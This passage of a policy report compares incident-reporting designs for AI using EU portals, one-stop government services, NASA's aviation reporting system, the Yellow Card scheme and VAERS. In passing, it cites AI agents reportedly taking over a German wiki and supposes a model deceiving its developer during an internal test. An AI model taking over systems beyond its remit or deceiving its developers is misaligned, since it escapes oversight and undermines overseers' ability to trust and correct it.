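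The Council adopted its position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) summarises it as a national entry point in each member state, an EU-level information point, and provisions for more harmonised and cross-border notification. This goes further than the six governments' request in March that countries centralise their own reporting points "where feasible". For a company that operates in a single country, it would be about as useful as the Commission's portal, provided that the government connects all the relevant authorities, but it would be much less useful for a company that operates in many countries.

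The European Parliament has yet to decide. Its committees on industry and civil liberties published a joint draft report on 25 June that included cybersecurity measures, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The draft also asks the Commission to adopt common templates for data breach notifications, written by the European Data Protection Board, according to CENTR's *EU policy update June 2026* (2026). On 7 December, Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, reported that Parliament's talks had paused because of disagreements within the European People's Party, the largest group. Parliament can't begin negotiating with the Council until it has agreed its position, and the European portal could still return in those negotiations.

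### Common templates without a common portal

Common templates are the one reform that nearly everyone in the dispute supports. The six governments wanted a common set of data for notifications, and the Commission stressed common templates for NIS2 in its slides. The Council's June draft and Parliament's draft report included a common template for data breaches. Common templates for NIS2 reports followed in May 2026.

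Each template mostly standardises reporting under one law across 27 countries. A company that reports a cyberattack in Spain and Poland benefits, because it can answer the same questions in both countries. A Spanish hospital with a single leak benefits much less, because it would still have one form for NIS2 and another for the GDPR. If the leak also triggered a reporting duty under the AI Act, the manufacturer would use a third. To help the hospital, the forms would have to share basic questions, such as when the event began and whom it affected, and define terms the same way.

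Financial regulators have gone further towards a format that works across borders and laws. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates major economies' financial authorities, published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a set of standard data fields for reporting operational incidents at financial firms, including cyberattacks. Authorities can adopt all or some of the fields and use the same ones from the first report on an incident to the last. A machine-readable version lets a bank's software fill in reports to several regulators from one internal record.

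Banks could already use FIRE to report some AI incidents. If a bank's fraud-detection model fails and blocks thousands of payments, the bank can describe the disruption whether the cause was an attacker or a bad software update. A lending model that runs smoothly but discriminates against some applicants is harder to fit into a format designed for disruptions. FIRE's main weakness is that it is voluntary. If each regulator adopts a different selection of fields and adds its own, banks will again have to fill in a different form for each regulator.

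Unlike a portal, a template creates no new target for attackers and leaves firms in contact with the authorities they know. In practice, it also has to come before a portal, as with the overlapping American duties. But a template doesn't help a firm that has never heard of the authority it should notify, and it doesn't forward a report to a second authority.

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities have studied what a central hub would add once a template exists. DORA gives financial firms across the EU the same definition of a major incident, forms and deadlines, which is roughly what the six governments want before anyone builds a portal. DORA also required the supervisors to examine whether firms should report to a single EU hub. Their report, published in January 2025, compared the existing system, in which firms report to national authorities, with the same system plus better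 data sharing between authorities, and with a fully centralised system.

DORA took effect in the same month, so the supervisors had no reports under the new rules to show how well the existing arrangement worked. They could judge it now, because firms across the EU have filed under the same definition and deadlines for almost two years, but through different national channels. If similar banks report more incidents, or leave fewer fields blank, in countries with a better channel, the definition and deadlines can't explain the difference. Differences in national supervision still might, so the strongest comparison would follow the same banks before and after their country changed its reporting channel.

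## What does the history of one-stop government services show about take-up?

One-stop government services usually attracted fewer users than their planners expected when use was voluntary. Use rose sharply where governments made the services compulsory. It also rose where a one-stop office gave people something they wanted, such as the right to trade, though in Mexico only by about 5 per cent. A firm that reports an AI incident gets nothing comparable in return. These services are therefore better evidence on whether firms will find and use a portal than on whether they will report a failure they could keep secret.

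### A counter, a database or an agency

A one-stop shop is a place, physical or online, where people can deal with several public bodies at once. The bodies may share only a counter, while keeping separate staff and files. They may share data, so that applicants don't have to bring one office a certificate issued by another. Or they may merge into a single agency.

Norway merged its national pensions and employment agencies, and between 2006 and 2009 it opened local offices that the new agency shared with municipal social services. People could go to one office for all three services, though the national and municipal governments still ran it together.

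In *One-stop shops for social welfare*, Askim, Fimreite and colleagues compare one-stop shop reforms in three countries by the shops' tasks, participating bodies, instruments and autonomy. All three reforms involved mergers and were meant to give people a single entrance, but the results differed in important ways. For an AI portal, autonomy may matter most. A hospital would save far more work if the portal's staff could rule that one report satisfies three reporting duties than if they could only forward the report.

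A shared counter resembles a single entry point for incident reports, and a merged agency resembles a single recipient authority. Shared data has no close equivalent among the five degrees of unification. It would let an AI regulator read what a hospital had already told the data protection authority, so the hospital would not have to file a second report.

### Europe's Points of Single Contact

The EU's Services Directive of 2006 required every member state to open a Point of Single Contact by the end of 2009, a website where service providers such as architects and caterers could find the rules for doing business and complete all the formalities, at home or in another EU country. By the deadline, 21 of the 27 countries had one.

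When testers tried the portals in 2011, they found information on 81 per cent of the procedures in their sample but could complete only 24 per cent entirely online. Forty per cent of businesses found it very difficult to complete procedures. Only 30 per cent of the study's focus group participants knew that their country had such a portal. If those participants were typical and awareness was unrelated to the procedure a business needed, a business would have both known about the portal and been able to complete its procedure there in only about 7 per cent of cases (0.30 × 0.24).

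Most of the portals mainly sent visitors to other authorities' websites, so they were closer to information points than single entry points. They were easier to use in countries where the authorities had standardised their information and procedures, which supports the case for introducing common templates before a common portal.

Progress was slow. The OECD's *One-Stop Shops for Citizens and Business* reports that in a 2015 assessment the portals scored 54 per cent on average and 41 per cent for access by users from other countries. The European Commission's *Points of Single Contact* shows that in 2017 only 10 of 30 countries gave sufficiently detailed information about procedures, even though the portals had assessed themselves, with random checks by the Commission. In 2018 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against every member state.

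The European Court of Auditors (2026) surveyed the portals again in June 2025. Businesses could complete all formalities online in only six countries. Of the 16 countries with one central portal, only France, Poland and Sweden met all the directive's requirements. More than half of the countries with a central portal received fewer than 50 requests a year from businesses elsewhere in the EU, and about a third did not track these requests.

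These numbers measure cross-border demand. Domestic use more than doubled in the Czech Republic between 2010 and 2011 and rose by about 80 per cent in Belgium. Six governments opposed a European cyber portal because most firms operate in only one or a few countries, and the low foreign figures give that argument some support. But foreign businesses may also have given up, since in 13 countries businesses could not use their national electronic identity with all the contact points.

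Login rules made a large difference from the start. In 2011, the portals with no technical barriers for foreigners accepted scanned documents and required, at most, a username and password. Many others required an official electronic identity or signature, and only about half of those accepted any issued abroad. An AI authority that wants to hear of a disruption within two days should probably accept a first report from an unverified sender and check the sender's identity afterwards.

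The Commission's early estimate of the portals' benefits also deserves caution. In 2012 it calculated that they were worth about 0.13 per cent of the EU's GDP by attributing to them the fall in the time, cost and number of steps needed to start a business between 2003–04 and 2011, adjusted for how complete each portal was. Portugal made company registration much faster in 2005, before the directive existed, so a calculation of this kind counts gains from reforms that the portals did not contribute to.

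### What the Single Digital Gateway changed

The Single Digital Gateway, which opened in 2020, links national websites, assistance services and online procedures through a portal called Your Europe. It has largely succeeded in attracting visitors. According to the European Commission's *First Implementation Report on the Single Digital Gateway* (2023), Your Europe had about 43 million visits in 2022, and the national pages linked to it had another 63 million. About three quarters of portal users surveyed said they had found the information they wanted.

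The Commission also estimates that the gateway saves businesses about €2.5 million a year. It multiplied the 120,000 hours that visitors spent on the business pages by the hourly cost of legal advice. This method would double the estimated savings from a page if confusing text made it take twice as long to read. An AI authority should not judge its portal by traffic or time on the site.

Completing a procedure remains harder than reading about it. For *eGovernment Benchmark 2026*, Van der Linden, Enzerink and colleagues (2026) sent testers to government websites in November 2025. The gateway's business procedures scored 96 out of 100 for online availability to domestic users and 71 for users from other EU countries. Across the services they tested, digital delivery of the result scored 76 for domestic users and 49 for those from other EU countries, because authorities often still post the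 certificate or ask the applicant to collect it. The gateway also doesn't lead to every older portal. The European Court of Auditors found that users could not reach the contact points of six countries through it.

The gateway's most ambitious part is the Once-Only Technical System, which lets authorities share data as well as a portal. A student who applies to a university abroad can ask the university to fetch proof of earlier qualifications from the authority that holds it. Once the student approves the exchange, the authority sends the document directly to the university.

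This system officially went live in December 2023. *OOTS in production in the European Union* (2026) describes it as operational in all 27 countries and counts 95 connected authorities at the start of 2026. Yet van der Linden and colleagues gave it a score of zero, because their testers found no country where an ordinary user could retrieve documents through it. They add that 21 countries are now technically ready, up from two in 2024, and that 13 have begun their first transactions with real users. A portal can therefore launch years before it saves anyone a form. For an AI portal, the more informative figure would be the number of authorities that accept its reports without also asking for their own form.

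Your Europe also has a page for reporting obstacles people have met in the EU's single market. This is the part of the gateway most like incident reporting, since the authorities use the reports to find patterns and don't solve the reporter's own problem. The page received 1,511 reports between December 2020 and September 2023, and only a fifth of them concerned businesses. That is about 550 reports a year, or roughly one for every 80,000 visits at 2022 traffic levels.

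Most visitors had probably met no obstacle, so the ratio is not a reporting rate. SOLVIT, a free EU service that tries to resolve individual disputes with public authorities, is a more useful comparison. It handled about 2,200 cases in 2022, four times as many, although it accepts a narrower range of complaints. The European Commission notes that people using the obstacle page did not always understand that it wouldn't solve their own case. Some of the 1,511 reports may have come from people who hoped for help, so clearer instructions could reduce the number further.

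### Filing from accounting software

Australia tried to make reporting easier without sending businesses to a new website. Under Standard Business Reporting, which reached software companies in 2010, government agencies agreed on common definitions for the items on their forms. Accounting software could then match those items to a company's books, fill in a return and send it straight to the agency. According to the Australian Taxation Office, the shared dictionary grew to almost 6,000 terms used in more than 300 government forms.

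The Australian Treasury's *Whole-of-government benefits framework* explains that the 2007 business case forecast that businesses would save A$795 million a year by 2013–14. Most of the forecast savings were time saved by using the new software, so the total depended on how many businesses would use it. Early on, SmartCompany reported only 25 lodgements. An accountants' representative blamed software companies, many of which had not yet updated their products.

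Evans, Tran Nam and Zakowska (2019), in *Standard Business Reporting*, interviewed agencies, software developers and accountants and surveyed businesses. They concluded that the forecast was too high and that take-up had fallen well short of it, mostly because very few businesses and accountants had heard of the scheme. This fits with the lack of software support, since businesses had little chance to hear of a function their software lacked, and developers had little reason to add one that no customer had asked for.

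The benefit to each user may also have been small. Public Accountant's *The standardisation of accounting data* cites small firms that reported "only a small saving in time" from one service built on the scheme. Businesses often ignored the scheme's optional parts. Its login credential did somewhat better, largely because many small firms needed it to file their regular activity statements.

A tax official admitted that "not very much happened" from 2010 to 2014, according to iTnews' *Tax office claims $1 billion in savings from SBR*. Use of SBR then rose steeply, especially in superannuation, Australia's workplace pension system. Over the same period, the government phased in a requirement for employers to send pension contribution data electronically in a standard format, which probably explains much of the increase.

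A later scheme suggests the same thing. Since December 2020, Australian businesses have been able to exchange invoices directly between their accounting programs. The function was in the software, but using it was voluntary. Adams reports in *Now, the ATO is set to double down on the time-saving scheme* that about 25,000 of an estimated 2.5 million businesses had joined after two years.

The Netherlands developed a similar reporting standard and also saw little voluntary use for years. It then made the standard compulsory for income and corporation tax returns that businesses file from software, starting in 2013, for VAT returns a year later, and after that for small companies' annual accounts. This requirement moved most business tax filers to the new channel within about two years, whereas Australia had achieved little take-up in four.

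A comparison of two countries can't rule out other explanations, and Dutch software companies may have been readier. The Dutch rule also changed only how businesses filed. Businesses already had to file the returns, and the tax authority already knew which ones had to, so take-up of the channel rose without any reason for the number of returns to change. In the earlier illustration, where authorities hear of 60 out of 1,000 AI incidents, a government could reach 100 per cent take-up by ordering firms to send every report through a portal, but coverage would still be 6 per cent.

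### Faster registration in Mexico and Portugal

The best measurements of the effects of one-stop services come from business registration. In 2002, Mexican municipalities began opening offices where owners of low-risk businesses could complete local, state and federal formalities together. The average time to complete them fell from about 30 days to less than two. Because the offices opened at different dates, researchers could compare municipalities that had one with those that did not yet have one.

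The economist Miriam Bruhn studied the reform using the national employment survey and found that it raised the number of registered businesses in eligible industries by 5 per cent. The new owners were mostly former employees. People who were already running unregistered businesses were no more likely to register than before.

David Kaplan, Eduardo Piedra and Enrique Seira used social security records, which cover only firms with registered employees. They also found an increase of about 5 per cent, but in the number of new firms each month, and most of the effect was gone after 15 months. This effect is considerably smaller than Bruhn's. If a tenth of all firms are new in any year, 5 per cent more new firms for 15 months adds only about 0.6 per cent to the total number of firms. Bruhn's survey also included people who worked alone, which may account for some of the gap.

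Portugal went further in 2005, when it began letting entrepreneurs create a company in a single visit of less than an hour. The process had previously taken around two months and involved several agencies. The one-stop offices opened at different times in different counties, and Lee Branstetter and colleagues used this variation to find that they led to about 17 per cent more start-ups in eligible industries. The additional firms were typically small, had less educated owners, and operated in farming, construction or retail. They were also less likely to survive their first two years than comparable firms from before the reform.

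The Portuguese result resembles the Ugandan drug safety trial, in which an app mostly brought in reports of non-serious reactions. In both cases, an easier route attracted people who had found the old one slightly more effort than it was worth. This is not necessarily a drawback for incident reporting, because a recruitment agency with ten employees may know of a serious fault in a widely used product but have given up on the form.

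Bruhn's finding about unregistered owners is more worrying for an AI portal. Many of them had presumably avoided the authorities for reasons other than paperwork, such as tax, and faster registration did not remove those reasons. An experiment in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, tested this more directly. Unregistered firms were not persuaded to register by information alone, or by information combined with free registration and a year of accountancy help. But a visit from a municipal inspector raised the chance of registering by 21 to 27 percentage points. A firm that has decided to hide an AI incident is more like these firms than like a Portuguese entrepreneur put off by queues.

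### Reporting a death once

The United Kingdom's Tell Us Once service is the closest in structure to incident reporting, because one event concerns many authorities. When someone registers a death in England, Scotland or Wales, the registrar can offer the service on the spot or provide a reference number to use online or by telephone. The family gives the details once, and the service passes them to the tax authority, the pensions and benefits department, the passport and driving licence agencies and the local council.

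Families hear about Tell Us Once when they register a death, at an appointment they have to make anyway, usually within days of the death. The registrar has also already confirmed the death, so a pension office doesn't need to investigate it. AI reporting could borrow the first feature. A hospital's existing form for patient safety incidents could ask whether software influenced the decision, then offer to send the answers to the AI regulator.

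The second feature is much harder to copy. After a suspected misdiagnosis, nobody has a certificate stating that the AI system caused the harm. Each authority would still have to investigate for itself, even if they all received the same report.

### How far does the comparison hold?

One-stop government services are a limited guide to incident reporting because the two differ in what users get in return and in whether the authority can tell who has stayed away.

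| | What the user gets | Can the authority tell who has stayed away? |
|---|---|---|
| Business registration | The right to trade openly | Partly, because inspectors can visit a shop |
| Tax return through software | Less typing and no penalty for a missing return | Yes, because it knows which businesses owe returns |
| Tell Us Once | Fewer calls and letters, and less risk of having to repay a pension | Yes, because the death is already on the register |
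| Single market obstacle page | No solution to the user's own case | No |
| AI incident report | Perhaps advice or a lower penalty, but also a risk of investigation and lawsuits | Rarely |

The Once-Only Technical System relies on users to approve each exchange of documents, and they will usually refuse one that would count against them. This does little harm when a student is applying for a university place. But if an AI portal asked a provider's permission before showing a report to another regulator, the provider would tend to agree only when that regulator was unlikely to act. A portal therefore can't rely on consent in the same way when an authority has a legal right to the report.

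Awareness matters for AI incident portals too, since a firm can't use a portal it has never heard of. But firms are likely to forget general publicity before they need the portal. The European Commission promoted Your Europe with roadshows in 21 countries and a campaign by 79 influencers that reached over 9.5 million people. Your Europe covers topics such as travel and retirement, which interest millions of people at any time, whereas a small company may have one reportable AI incident in a decade. The instructions that come with an AI product, or the supplier's support page, would be a better place for a link to the portal.

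Connecting existing software to a portal is useful mainly for organisations that report often. Suppose the connection takes ten hours to set up and saves half an hour per report. A hospital that reports every week recovers the time in about five months, but a firm that reports once a year needs 20 years and should use a web form. The software can also fill in only the information it already holds. An accounting program contains nearly everything a tax return asks for, but an AI provider's logs may contain the model version and the time of a decision and nothing about what happened to the patient.

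Closing the old routes is the practice least suited to AI incident reporting, although it worked for the Dutch. If a business fails to switch to a new tax channel, the tax authority notices the missing return and sends a reminder. An AI authority that closes its email address may lose a report from a small clinic and never know it existed. It would be safer to keep the old addresses open, have staff enter whatever arrives into the new system, and treat a report as on time if it reached any of the authorities before the deadline.

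## Should companies, employees and the public use the same channel?

Companies, employees and the public can share a website, but each group's reports need different rules. A company that must report a death needs a different form and different protection from an engineer who thinks an employer is hiding one. American aviation gets candid accounts of mistakes by sending them to an agency that can't punish anyone. Health regulators also take reports from the public, which bring in new information as well as noise. An AI portal could collect both kinds of report if it labelled each one by source and told people, before they wrote it, how authorities could use it.

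### Why American pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

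In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, opened a voluntary reporting programme and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* recounts that many in the industry still distrusted the programme because the agency collecting the reports could also punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power over pilots' licences, to take over. The FAA paid for the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. This is only one episode, but it suggests that people trust a promise of leniency more when the regulator never learns who filed.

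Anyone can report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), online or by post, and NASA offers separate forms for pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. Reporters put their name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clarify a detail. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as the only proof of filing. It removes anything else that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report.

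If several people report the same event, NASA combines their accounts into one record, but it doesn't discourage duplicates. Officials explained in AIN's *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2007) that each crew member must file separately to be protected and that several accounts give a fuller picture.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections. The FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

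- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence or qualification;
- the FAA had found no violation by that person in the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports of crimes and accidents get neither protection. NASA sends crime reports to the Justice Department and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. It also sends both to the FAA without removing the names. The remaining reports mostly describe near misses, hazards and rule violations that did no serious harm.

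Under these rules, filing a report works like insurance against a penalty. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude, the FAA has a 2 per cent chance of finding out, and a suspension would cost the pilot $10,000. The report is worth $200 on average (0.02 × $10,000) and takes perhaps half an hour. Filing can't raise the chance of discovery, because NASA won't tell the FAA who sent the report. In Laube and Böhme's model of breach reporting, by contrast, a firm that reports always reveals its failure.

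### Volume and bias in the aviation reports

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It received 106,087 in 2023 and an average of 11,000 a month in 2025, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip* (2025). By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million in total.

NASA called the 2023 increase a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but the number of reports also depends on the number of flights. Reports fell by 39 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Airlines can also send reports electronically from their internal systems to NASA, so some of the growth may come from reports that employees had already written for their employers.

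The FAA's page about the ASRS database lists several biases in the reports. Most reports are never verified, and even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. Some people file mainly to reduce their own blame, though the FAA thinks this is becoming rarer. Awareness of the system and willingness to report differ between occupations. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to measure trends, but considers them very effective for finding hazards.

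NASA adds fewer than 20 per cent of the reports to its public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, and it has issued about one safety alert for every 280 reports. That ratio is tolerable because a single report can be very useful. In 2023, for example, an alert led the FAA to correct a chart whose holding pattern (the loop aircraft fly while they wait) did not match the one on the chart controllers were using.

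ASRS provides weaker evidence about reports from the public. Of the 8,846 reports it received in February 2026, pilots sent 69 per cent, cabin crew 15 per cent, and controllers and mechanics 3 per cent each. The military and everyone else, including any passengers, together sent 8 per cent.

Alongside ASRS, the FAA runs separate voluntary programmes for companies and their employees, which also offer relief from enforcement, according to AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023). Companies and employees must still file any reports the law requires. A mechanic can therefore write one account and send it to two systems with different legal rules, which is a better model for an AI portal than a single pool of reports.

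### Europe's combined system

The EU put compulsory and voluntary aviation reporting into one law, Regulation 376/2014, which took effect in November 2015. Aviation staff must report certain dangerous events within 72 hours and may report anything else they think relevant to safety. National authorities copy the reports to a central European repository. Countries already had to run compulsory systems. The regulation added voluntary systems, a common list of reportable events, standard data fields and stronger protection for reporters.

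That protection is based on a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. Aviation authorities receive the reports directly, without an intermediary like NASA, and must use them only to improve safety.

The number of reports submitted to the repository each year rose by about 45 per cent, from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020). Growing air traffic explains part of the increase. The Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) estimated how many reports traffic alone would have produced, and the actual number rose well above that trend.

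The regulation therefore probably increased reporting, but it is hard to say which part of it was responsible. Staff may have felt safer about reporting, or companies may have been meeting a wider duty to report. Most countries store compulsory and voluntary reports together without marking which is which. An AI authority that merges the two kinds should record whether the law required each report.

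The repository's running total is a poor guide to growth in reporting. The *Annual Safety Review 2014* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, put the total at 953,633 reports at the end of 2014, but the Commission later gave 1,125,264 for the same date. Late uploads could explain the gap. If so, some of the later growth may also be old reports that were uploaded late.

The European Commission concluded that reports had become considerably more complete, and national authorities agreed. But at one workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to a report after they sent it. Some authorities also spent so much time collecting and processing reports that they had little time left to analyse them.

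Reporting grew even though the legal protection had gaps. Eleven countries had not designated a body to uphold just culture, and only seven had any arrangement with their judicial authorities about using reports in court. Staff may have trusted how their authority treated reporters in practice more than its formal protections, or the legal duty to report may have mattered more than the protection. The European figures support both explanations about equally, so they are weaker evidence that confidentiality matters than the FAA's failed first attempt.

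### What patients added to the Yellow Card scheme

In 2005, the UK began letting patients across the country report drug side effects through its Yellow Card scheme. Avery and colleagues (2011) compared the reports that patients and health professionals sent over the next two years. About a fifth of the 26,129 reports came from patients.

Patients typically listed three suspected reactions per report, compared with two for professionals. Patients also described symptoms in more detail and more often explained how a reaction had affected their lives. The two groups reported a similar proportion of serious reactions overall but differed in which drugs and symptoms they reported. A form limited to clinical codes would have left out much of what patients added.

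The researchers then ran a statistical search for unusual pairs of drug and reaction, first with professionals' reports alone and then with patients' reports included. Adding the patients' reports produced more potential warnings than it removed. The combined data pointed to 47 serious reactions that the drugs' official product information did not mention. These were leads for assessors to follow up, and some may have been false.

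Some warnings disappeared when the researchers added the patients' reports, just as non-serious reports diluted some warnings in the EU's drug database. If each report is labelled with its sender, analysts can avoid this problem by running the search on professionals' reports alone, then on patients', then on both.

Patients' reports to the scheme are also nearly as complete as those from professionals. On this evidence, including the public doesn't lower the quality of individual reports much, and it makes the statistics less useful only if analysts can't separate the groups. However, few people took part, and in a 2009 survey for the evaluation, only 8.5 per cent of the public had heard of the scheme.

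### VAERS and the misuse of raw counts

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) shows the risks of openness more clearly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA have run it since 1990. Anyone can report a health problem that followed a vaccination, while manufacturers and health workers must report certain events. All reports go into one database, and the public can download a version without names.

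VAERS has found real dangers. In 1999, fifteen reports of a bowel obstruction in infants led the CDC to suspend its recommendation of a new rotavirus vaccine, which the manufacturer later withdrew. During the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, VAERS helped to identify a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. Oster and colleagues reviewed 1,991 reports of the condition and found that 1,626, or 82 per cent, met the medical definition. These cases show that an open system can still detect rare harm, but they don't show that the public's own reports detected it, because health workers sent many of the reports.

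The open system also accepted false reports. A doctor named Jim Laidler reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and staff removed the report only after contacting him and getting his consent. Goodman and Nordin (2006) also found a previously unnoticed rise in reports connected with lawsuits over vaccine injuries. Such reports could make a suspected harm look more common just as a court was considering it.

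The worst misuse of VAERS came from campaigners who presented its report totals as deaths that Covid-19 vaccines had caused. Rosenblum and colleagues examined the first six months of mRNA vaccination against Covid-19, when Americans received almost 300 million doses and VAERS received 340,522 reports about them. About 92 per cent concerned non-serious events, but 4,496 concerned deaths. Health workers had to report any death after a Covid-19 vaccination, whatever its cause.

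Coincidence alone produces many apparent harms. If a million older people each have a 4 per cent chance of dying in a year, about 770 of them will die in the week after a vaccination even if the vaccine is harmless (1,000,000 × 0.04 × 7 / 365). Similarly, some users of a popular chatbot will fall seriously ill in the week after asking it for medical advice, regardless of what it told them.

In response, the agencies require visitors to the database to acknowledge a warning that a report doesn't prove cause. Staff request medical records for serious cases and compare the number of events with the number expected by chance. If a pattern looks suspicious, researchers test it in a separate system of health records, where they can compare vaccinated people with others. These steps worked well for the agencies' own decisions, but the warning didn't stop other people from publishing raw totals.

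Hiding the data would have made people more suspicious and kept outside researchers from checking the agencies' work. An AI authority could publish each report count beside the number of users and the share of reports its staff had confirmed. It often won't know the number of users unless developers have to supply it, so lawmakers should consider requiring developers to include it with their incident reports.

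### Mixed designs for AI

In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a "hybrid" AI reporting system that would combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Mandatory reports cover defined serious events, and the other two types can catch harms that legislators did not foresee or companies did not notice.

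*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favours a similar mix of compulsory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers and offering a safe harbour to outside evaluators. Evaluators matter because they can reveal incidents that a company has not made public, as independent researchers did when OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Researchers who could be sued for testing a model have good reason not to report what they find.

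On California's portal, developers and members of the public both supply the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. Developers can answer the last two items much more easily than the public, who can't see inside the company and may never have read the legal definition. A public form would probably work better if it asked what happened and which product the person was using, and left the classification to staff.

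The law exempts reports from California's public records rules, which reduces the risk of bad publicity. But it has no equivalent of the FAA's promise not to use reports in enforcement.

Employees have a separate route. California bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who warn the Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if those staff are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates. A director involved in a concern doesn't receive the company's quarterly summary of it. Other employees are protected only by the state's general whistleblower law, although an engineer outside the safety team may be the one who notices a problem.

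The EU separates the channels more fully. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an encrypted whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a model provider. They can report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office without giving their names. The EU's general protection against retaliation was due to cover these reports from August 2026.

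Whistleblowers need a channel separate from the one their company uses. Employees will probably not report a problem if they have to log in to the company's portal account, or if their warning appears beside the company's own reports. Their reports are also most useful when they contradict the company's official version of events. An employee could have told the AI Office about the wiki event during the weeks when OpenAI's leadership knew about it but had said nothing publicly.

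### Should authorities be able to punish firms for what they report?

The case for limiting enforcement is strongest for near misses. Authorities would not hear of most of them unless someone reported them, and the FAA's experience suggests that people withhold these reports from anyone who can punish them. AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own systems, so regulators depend on the companies' candour even more than the FAA depends on that of pilots.

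The argument from aviation is weaker when the reporter is a company. A pilot gains nothing from an honest mistake and may die in the crash, whereas a company can save money by skipping tests, and the people it harms are usually outsiders. If reporting a failure waived the penalty, a negligent company could release an unsafe triage tool and keep selling it as long as it reported each failure on time.

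The ASRS conditions address part of this objection because they deny protection for accidents and deliberate violations, and to anyone with a recent record of violations. If the same conditions applied to AI, a provider would get no protection if its tool had killed a patient or if it had broken the rules two years earlier.

The ban on using derived information is harder to apply to AI. If an aircraft strays from its altitude, the FAA can learn of it from radar without the pilot's report, so the ban protects the pilot from only one source of evidence. If a model deceives its developer during an internal test, the developer's report may be the only way an authority learns of it. Everything the authority later finds would then derive from that report, so the ban could give the company complete immunity.

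Removing names would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. The European Union's aviation regulation defines anonymisation to include removing an organisation's name and any details that could reveal who reported, but the Commission found that people in small organisations could still be traced from the circumstances. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a description of the model would often identify the company. A clinic reporting a fault in a common scheduling tool would be much harder to trace.

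The reports may also contain more sensitive material. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts, notes that describing an incident with an AI agent may require its memory, messages and logs of the tools it used. The experts warned that such data could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system. The paper adds that nobody has settled whether reports should help engineers reproduce a failure or help courts decide who is liable. A company will share its logs more readily if it knows beforehand which of these purposes they will serve.

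For compulsory reports, a reduced penalty is a better compromise than immunity. Leaving aside paperwork and publicity, a firm saves money by reporting only if

penalty after reporting < chance of discovery × penalty after silence

Suppose the full penalty is €10 million. If a firm that stays silent has a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty after reporting must be below €500,000 to give the firm a reason to report. If whistleblowers and public reports raise that chance to 30 per cent, the penalty after reporting can be almost €3 million. Good channels for employees and the public therefore let an authority obtain companies' reports with less leniency.

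The EU's Code of Practice takes a more modest step by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office can still investigate and impose a fine. This approach works well for serious incidents but does little to encourage reports of near misses that the law doesn't cover.

A design that meets both concerns would divide the reports behind the portal as follows.

| Report | Recipient | Use in enforcement |
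|---|---|---|
| Serious incident that a company must report | The regulator | Allowed, with a lower penalty for prompt and full reporting, except after deliberate or grossly negligent conduct |
| Near miss or hazard that a company or its staff report voluntarily | A body with no power to punish | Barred, except for crimes and serious harm |
| Employee's allegation of a breach or cover-up | The enforcement authority, through a separate secure tool | Allowed against the company, with protection for the employee |
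| Suspected harm reported by the public | The regulator's screening staff | Allowed as a lead, once staff have checked it |

None of these limits should stop injured people from suing on evidence they obtain elsewhere. The bar on using near-miss reports should also leave the regulator free to act on evidence from other sources and to order a company to fix a dangerous system. The FAA similarly promises not to punish people on the basis of their reports but still corrects the hazards those reports reveal.

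The near-miss route also needs an organization to run it. In Europe, the AI Office can fine the companies that report to it, an arrangement that pilots distrusted in 1975. A public research institute without enforcement powers could run the route instead, but removing names from reports would rarely hide a leading developer's identity from the AI Office. These developers would have to rely mainly on a law that forbids the office from using what they report.

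## How should reports be collected and handled, and how can success be measured?

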